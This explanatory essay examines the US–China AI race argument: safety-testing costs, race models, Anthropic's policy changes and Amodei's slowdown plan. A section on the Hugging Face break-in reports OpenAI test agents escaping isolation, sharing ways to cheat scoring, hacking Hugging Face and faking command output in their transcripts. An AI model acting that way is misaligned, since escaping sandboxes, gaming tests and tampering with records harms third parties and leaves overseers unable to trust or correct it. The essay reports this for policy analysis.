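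When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed on something less ambitious: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

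Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), makes only the broader point on AI that Xi wanted it to stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump spoke out against global AI regulation.

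Neither government has accepted a limit that the other can check, so the agreements do not show that China would keep its word. But they weaken the claim that any restraint hands victory to China. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead.

### Who gains from the argument

Many people who warn about the race have something to gain from it. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In its advice to the government on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and asked for, among other things, looser copyright limits on the text it uses to train models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman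 told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose particular safeguards. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta had spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

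Companies can draw opposite conclusions from the same danger, and their conclusions tend to suit their businesses. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world and that export controls are misguided. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants stricter controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The government has not always acted as though it believed its own warnings. It allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-best class of AI chip, under licence. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, makes a serious argument that Chinese companies will be slower to build good chips of their own if they can buy American ones. But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

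Some people hold the view sincerely. Transformer accepts that some have legitimate concerns, and several of the officials behind Biden's chip controls came from universities and research institutes rather than AI companies. Anthropic gave up Pentagon work over its two limits, so it was not simply saying whatever would win contracts, though the Fudan researchers read even that as good publicity for a company preparing to sell shares. Critics of the race argument also have interests, and the newspaper that published Guo's reply belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. A motive makes a warning weaker evidence, but the warning may still be correct.

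### Whether there is a finish line

People in the flood town knew when the river would crest, but the AI race has no such date. The AI Action Plan compares it with the space race, which had an obvious winner once Americans had walked on the moon. Arbel and Tokson point out that nothing in AI corresponds to the moon landing, and that military technology has usually given one side an advantage only until the other side caught up. Anthropic, although it fears China far more than they do, also says that the word "race" gives a false impression that there is a finish line.

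If the AI race has no finish line, the claim that time is short depends on a critical window, a period in which a small lead becomes permanent. Anthropic thinks 2026 may prove to have been America's chance to break away. People have announced such windows before. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that the United States would probably lose its AI lead within a decade unless it acted. Five years later the country still leads, though the commission's supporters could say that it did act, by limiting chip exports from 2022.

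Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think this window might be different. If AI systems speed up the work of building better ones, the company with the best system could widen its lead over everyone else.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In early November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Later that month, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR analysed OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict unseen text. The models' errors had shrunk about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

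By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal measure of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had beaten the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

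About a month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing more recent work, or using the term loosely for any help AI gives researchers. Google also has a commercial reason to sound as advanced as its rivals.

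The reports could both be right, since they describe different companies and different measures. DeepMind also noted that a person still had to steer or contribute to 88 percent of its code changes. So AI does not yet work alone, but a company can move much faster while people are still steering. In June the AI researcher Gary Marcus had dismissed Anthropic's warnings on similar grounds, saying that better programming tools under human supervision were not self-improvement. METR's findings suggest that such tools can still speed up progress a great deal. Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns to slow progress, but so far OpenAI's figures show the opposite.

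The evidence therefore favours a real acceleration, at least at some American companies. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

A leader that speeds up extends its lead only if its rival speeds up less. Suppose the United States is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace, and now makes two months of progress every month. After a year, its lead will be 18 months if China still moves at the old pace, but only about eight and a half if China makes 1.8 months of progress every month. Anthropic says that Chinese companies also use American models to speed up their own research, but nobody has published an estimate like METR's for those companies. China's shortage of chips is a reason to expect the American lead to grow.

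If the American lead is growing, the country has more time for safeguards. A shrinking lead would be a better reason to hurry, but its length would still have to be compared with the time a safeguard takes. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a six-week safety check stops all its other work while China delays nothing. One check would reduce the lead to about four and a half months, and checks on four new models a year would use up nearly six months.

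## AI competition: what safeguards cost and what could be undone

A six-week safety check shortens a company's lead by six weeks only if all the company's other work stops in the meantime, which seldom happens. By the time a company tests a finished model, its chips are usually busy with the next one, so the check delays the release more than the research. Whether the safeguard is the obstacle to staying ahead therefore depends on how long the check lasts and how many chips and people it takes away from other work.

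### How long testing takes

AI companies publish few figures on testing times. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The company replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Skipping a test that takes days saves very little time compared with a lead of several months. Six months of testing is a serious delay, but OpenAI had apparently shortened its testing without any government suspending a rule.

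Reporting duties delay developers even less. A California law of September 2025, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't make them wait for approval. A company can write its reports while it trains a model, so abolishing these duties would save some staff time but would hardly speed up the model's release.

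Some tests really are slow. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to help it judge the biological risks of its models, and found that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. A rule that made companies wait for the results would delay them a lot. Instead of waiting, Anthropic treated the risk as real and added filters that block dangerous questions and answers, "at reasonable costs" by its own account. Vaccine makers saved time in a similar way in 2020, by doing slow and fast steps at once.

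Safety work also uses chips that could train stronger models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that puts half its computing power into making its AI more capable and needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the company halves its research share, it needs 22 months rather than 36, because its stock of chips doubles every six months and a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later step. By Gan's formula, moving a tenth of the research computing to safety would add about 18 days. These estimates assume that four times as many chips only double the pace of research. If chips matter more than that, safety work would cause a longer delay.

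### Whether rules slow companies down

Abiri uses the term "low drag" for the assumption that oversight slows AI development more than a country can tolerate. He thinks this is false because well-designed rules cause little delay and sometimes save time. After IBM adopted common standards for recording where data came from, it cleared outside data for use in 58 percent less time. Britain's financial regulator took 40 percent less time on average to authorise new businesses that had first tested their products under its supervision. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

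These examples show that a regulator can shorten a review, but the shorter review may still be long. A ten-month review would use up most or all of the American lead over China. The FDA got faster largely because the 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. A government could do the same for AI testing, which would shorten the delay without removing the safeguard. IBM's figures are weaker evidence because the company sells software for managing AI risks.

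The closest comparison is China, where regulators held back Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Once companies knew what to file, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. So a new rule can delay companies far more in its first year than later, and the race argument is stronger against a vague new rule than against a settled one. Abiri accepts that bad rules do real damage, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

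Arbel and Tokson also reject the race argument, but they think caution does slow development. They write that speed is "incompatible with caution" and would accept a slower pace to get safer systems. For the slowest tests, this seems closer to the truth than the view that caution causes almost no delay. They also expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits on AI progress, and waiving a safety test would not supply any of those.

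### Data centres and their permits

Long-term safeguards are most likely to get in the way of AI by slowing its electricity supply, because power plants need permits. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. The order also covers the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. Trump told agencies to exempt more projects from full environmental review, told the EPA to speed up permits under the clean air and water laws, and offered builders federal land. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but not wind or solar. It has no end date, so it changes the rules permanently instead of suspending them.

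Federal reviews seldom determine when a data centre opens. Most data centres stand on private land, and state and local officials issue most of their permits. Builders often wait several years for a grid connection or a large gas turbine. If the grid connection takes four years and a two-year review runs alongside it, skipping the review saves no time.

In the summer of 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. The local utility could not supply enough power at first, so instead of waiting, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air pollution permits. In the county health department's view, a portable turbine needed no permit if it stayed in one place for less than 364 days.

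In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the civil rights group NAACP, photographed 35 turbines from the air. It argued that the exemption did not cover machines of that size, and estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had several industrial polluters. The city ordered tests, which found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured but did not cover ozone, the main component of smog.

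xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, and the county granted one on 2 July for 15 turbines with pollution controls. The review therefore took about six months. If xAI had applied when it announced the project in June 2024, it could have had the permit around the end of that year. Running the turbines without one probably gained it several months of computing, so the safeguard really was an obstacle for xAI. But Nvidia could not make enough of these chips to meet demand. If xAI had waited, another company, most likely an American one, would probably have put them to use. A permit can hold up one company without holding up the country.

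xAI could also have fitted pollution controls from the start, which would have cost money and perhaps some weeks but would have spared the neighbours most of the smoke. Nobody declared an emergency in Memphis or suspended a rule in writing. Officials simply did not apply it, and the practice spread. In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on gas turbines in which it rejected the idea that portable ones need no air permit. By then xAI was running more turbines without permits for a second site, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also treated them as temporary.

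### What a company can take back

People who want to release AI quickly often argue that they can fix any problems afterwards. They are right about many faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI started to restore the earlier version three days later. Because the model runs on OpenAI's own computers, one change reached every user. Some people may have acted on bad advice in those three days, but it would be hard to justify delaying every update by months to prevent faults like this one.

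A company can't recall a model once somebody else has a copy. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, remove its safety training and pass it on. In early 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to selected researchers, and the weights leaked online in March. Abiri notes that the leak led to a family of models built on LLaMA, and Meta could not recall any of them.

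Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it and small companies build on it, and the risk is small if the model is weak. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to judge the danger correctly before publishing, because it can't take the weights back. Waiting a few months to test the model has option value, since the company can still publish later.

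Thieves could cause the same permanent release. According to a report by the research institute RAND, which Anthropic quotes, security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. This weakens the case for skipping safeguards to stay ahead of China, because China may steal a model that a rival country rushes to build but can't guard.

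Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, would be even harder to repair. People disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is, but in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its own systems for several days.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent was supposed to work in an isolated environment, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages, shared methods of cheating on the exercises, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models.

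Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the findings, the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive was to learn how the exercises were scored, so that cheating would pass. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

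Hugging Face could close the gaps in its defences and change its passwords, but it could not get back any data the agents had taken. METR did not examine how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because its agreement with OpenAI left those questions out. It looked at one week, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using message boards of this sort since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July.

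The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, they had faked the output of a command, although the fakes the investigators found were obvious trial runs. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original transcripts. The attempts still matter for the repair premise, because people can repair only the damage they find. When the EPA excused companies from pollution monitoring in 2020, officials lost track of emissions. An AI system that can edit its own logs could hide harm even if officials kept all monitoring requirements in place.

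OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, so a law requiring safety tests only before public release would not have applied to it. The agents also broke out during a test. Supporters of faster development can reasonably reply that OpenAI learned about a serious weakness while its agents were trying to score well on a test, and that engineers usually learn from small accidents. That argument holds only if the accidents stay small and somebody investigates them properly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least check the company's work, and to find out how training produced the behaviour. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

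### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Most AI safeguards are voluntary, so the companies that adopted them decide whether to keep them. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause.

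Anthropic gave three main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it could not make a convincing case to other companies or to governments. Washington had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. And one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone, especially on security. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful companies went on, those companies would lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

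Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that the promise had always contained an emergency clause, in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version also allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, less than two and a half years after the first, removed the rule, so Anthropic no longer needed an exception even to respond to ordinary competition.

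Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have brought heavy burdens. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, promised a public report on risks every three to six months, and published a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

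Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any lab's safety pledges. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any reports. They also argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds all of them.

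Anthropic says it will adopt stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead, so the pledge could return only on terms that Anthropic does not control. Any company that reasons this way will wait for the others. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so even the new promises are easy to change.

### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have modelled what happens when each competitor fears that caution will make it lose the race. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a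 disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures the enmity between teams, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to choose a level below s − Δ, so its own AI will work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it holds back instead, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). Cutting safety to win is therefore worthwhile for the runner-up only if

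s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader chooses s = Δ/e, which is as safe as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. The chance of disaster is 1 − s:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead 0.2 | Safety 0.2, disaster 80% | Safety 0.4, disaster 60% |
| Lead 0.5 | Safety 0.5, disaster 50% | Safety 1, disaster 0% |

The model gives a reason to keep a lead, which is Anthropic's argument for limiting China's access to chips. It gives an equally good reason to reduce hostility, for example through the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to hold. It gives no reason to drop safeguards to get further ahead, because a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions. A country with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 that lowers its safety level from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to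 80 percent in a race it was already winning. Defence Secretary Hegseth recommended something close to this in a memo that ranked moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Oddly, the chance falls to 50 and 80 percent if no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, because nobody learns that a rival is close behind.

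Real companies and countries can watch each other and adjust their safety levels, rather than choosing once and waiting for the result. They also differ in how much they fear each other, and some precautions barely slow them down.

### Later models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader does best to stop and let safety research catch up, even without a law requiring it. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and a company will race if it expects the other to, so politicians who keep announcing a race could help cause one.

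In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. A company that can hide its best models has time to build a large lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is closer to reality, since AI companies can respond to each other and do keep stronger models in-house.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) applies a similar idea to two countries that choose between a race and a moratorium. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, which leaves a 15 percent chance of disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If two equal countries both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that races alone and is certain to win can expect 0.85, so it gains by breaking a moratorium only if W is above 0.3. If a Chinese lead would mean permanent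 domination, W is close to 1 and a country will race. If Arbel and Tokson are right that no lead would be decisive, W is probably small and self-interest favours the moratorium.

Gan's model of three companies in one country supports Anthropic's complaint that restraint by one company achieves little. When the companies race, they take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule limited the share of computing power that all three spent on making AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. If only one company obeyed the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly.

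On 29 September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, because each company still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger. In the model, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent.

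The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model also leaves out the benefits to customers, and it has no foreign rival outside the common rule. The race argument is about such a rival, so the model is better evidence for a rule that covers American companies equally than for one that slows the United States alone.

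### The cost of waiting

Bostrom, one of the three people behind the 2013 model, has since argued that delay kills people too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

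He starts with life expectancy. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. If launching it today had a chance x of killing everyone, it would still raise life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33 percent.

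Bostrom then asks how long to wait for safety research to reduce the risk x. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 percent of them die in each year of delay. If x is 20 percent now, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings x below about 18 percent. In most of his calculations the best delay is from zero to a few years, though it is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. He would move quickly until a system is ready and then pause before releasing it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers learn most when they can study the real system.

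Unlike the race argument, this one does not depend on rivalry, since people die of heart disease whichever country is ahead. Both arguments favor hurrying at first, but they conflict once a system is ready. Bostrom wants to pause then, which is when a government that feared a rival would be most tempted to skip the tests. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or chips might pile up during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

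In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people alive today. He doubts that many of them would accept a large chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed. The reply was that the interests of people now alive are only one part of a fuller moral view.

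Counting future generations changes the answer a great deal, because extinction would end our lives and prevent all of theirs. For this reason, Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

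## Emergency arguments for slowing AI

If preventing extinction can justify a long delay, it might also justify giving up privacy or competition. Bostrom explored this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones also do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this owes a lot to luck. An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have built one by running an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city.

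Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless governments get much better at stopping dangerous individuals and restraining each other. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software passes suspicious recordings to human officers. He calculated that if this cost $140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its output. He was not recommending the system. He treated the hypothesis as one reason for such powers, which other reasons could outweigh, and warned that the powers could also help a tyrant.

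Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risk, criticized this way of thinking in a 2021 essay for BBC Future. He used the term "stomp reflex" for the habit of seizing emergency powers in response to a catastrophe, and argued that governments abuse those powers and often leave people less safe. Hungary's six years of decrees support his argument, as does the finding that countries whose constitutions grant wider emergency powers did not save more lives in natural disasters.

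Bostrom could answer that an abusive government is still better than extinction, but this justifies the powers only if they would prevent much of the harm. Mass surveillance would currently prevent very little of the harm from AI. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of chips, which only a few companies have, so a government could inspect those companies' data centres without monitoring private homes. Surveillance of ordinary people would become more useful if anyone could train or download a dangerous model.

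### Amodei's case for slowing down

Most current proposals to slow AI would control companies, not the public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The employees wanted the option of gaining time but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

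In September, Dario Amodei asked for AI development to be slowed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face that July. It did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

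Outsiders could check more of these claims than anyone could check about the missile gap. METR estimated the acceleration and investigated the break-in, although the companies limited what it could examine or publish. The 6-to-12-month timeline has less support, since Amodei offers it as a worry, without a calculation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also thinks AI systems could seize control within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and adds that there are many sceptics.

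Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law stands in the way.
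3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman promised the next day that OpenAI would do the same.

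Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens. He believes an extra year or two of such work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticises his condition that democracies keep their lead over China. The condition is hard to reconcile with a delay of a year or two if the lead is only several months. To delay for longer than its lead, the United States would have to extend the lead, for example by tightening chip controls, or persuade China to slow down too.

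Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that powerful AI could escape human control, yet assumes that the Chinese government would keep control of the AI it used to dominate others. Bauschard also fears that if China's leaders thought a large American lead was about to become permanent, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI to prevent it.

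### How much time the measures would buy

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

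Acting on its own, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will try out a 14-day waiting period.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods do more if companies keep to them throughout the period of fast progress:

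| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Gould and Bostock assumed a 60-day wait, while Lifland's figures in the second row are for 60 to 90 days. Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not an independent check. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait slows researchers only a little because they keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

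None of these delays comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car. Lifland also welcomes the measures but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if China was determined to race, and then the United States should go as slowly as the competition allowed.

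The estimate for the training delay also weakens the race argument. If it is right, a six-week safety check would shorten the United States' lead by only a few days, provided other research continued. Advocates of racing and of slowing down can both overestimate the effect of a short pause.

### Competition law

The second step of Amodei's plan faces a legal obstacle in the Sherman Act, the American law that has banned agreements that restrain trade since 1890. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement of this kind.

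Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. When a society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, it argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead also argues that a joint pause would need firm commitments, notice to the other companies, inspections and penalties, all of which would help to prove in court that the companies had an illegal agreement.

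Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. The waiver is the only part of his plan that clearly suspends a long-term safeguard. Constantin notes that the European Union could not easily grant one because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

Competition law is only partly holding up the response. Altman soon said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later its policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those companies and Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns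 are fake. The lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, but the companies talked despite it, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission for its own delay.

AI companies could also slow down without a waiver. If Congress ordered every company to stop at a given danger threshold, obeying the order would not be a conspiracy, but Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. A faster option is for federal competition officials to answer companies' questions quickly, without suspending the safeguard. In March 2020, they promised to do so within seven days for joint Covid-19 projects. But such answers would not bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors, so companies would still face some legal risk.

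### The lawsuit to halt new models

On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. Four of the five companies are also defendants in a separate lawsuit for agreeing to slow down.

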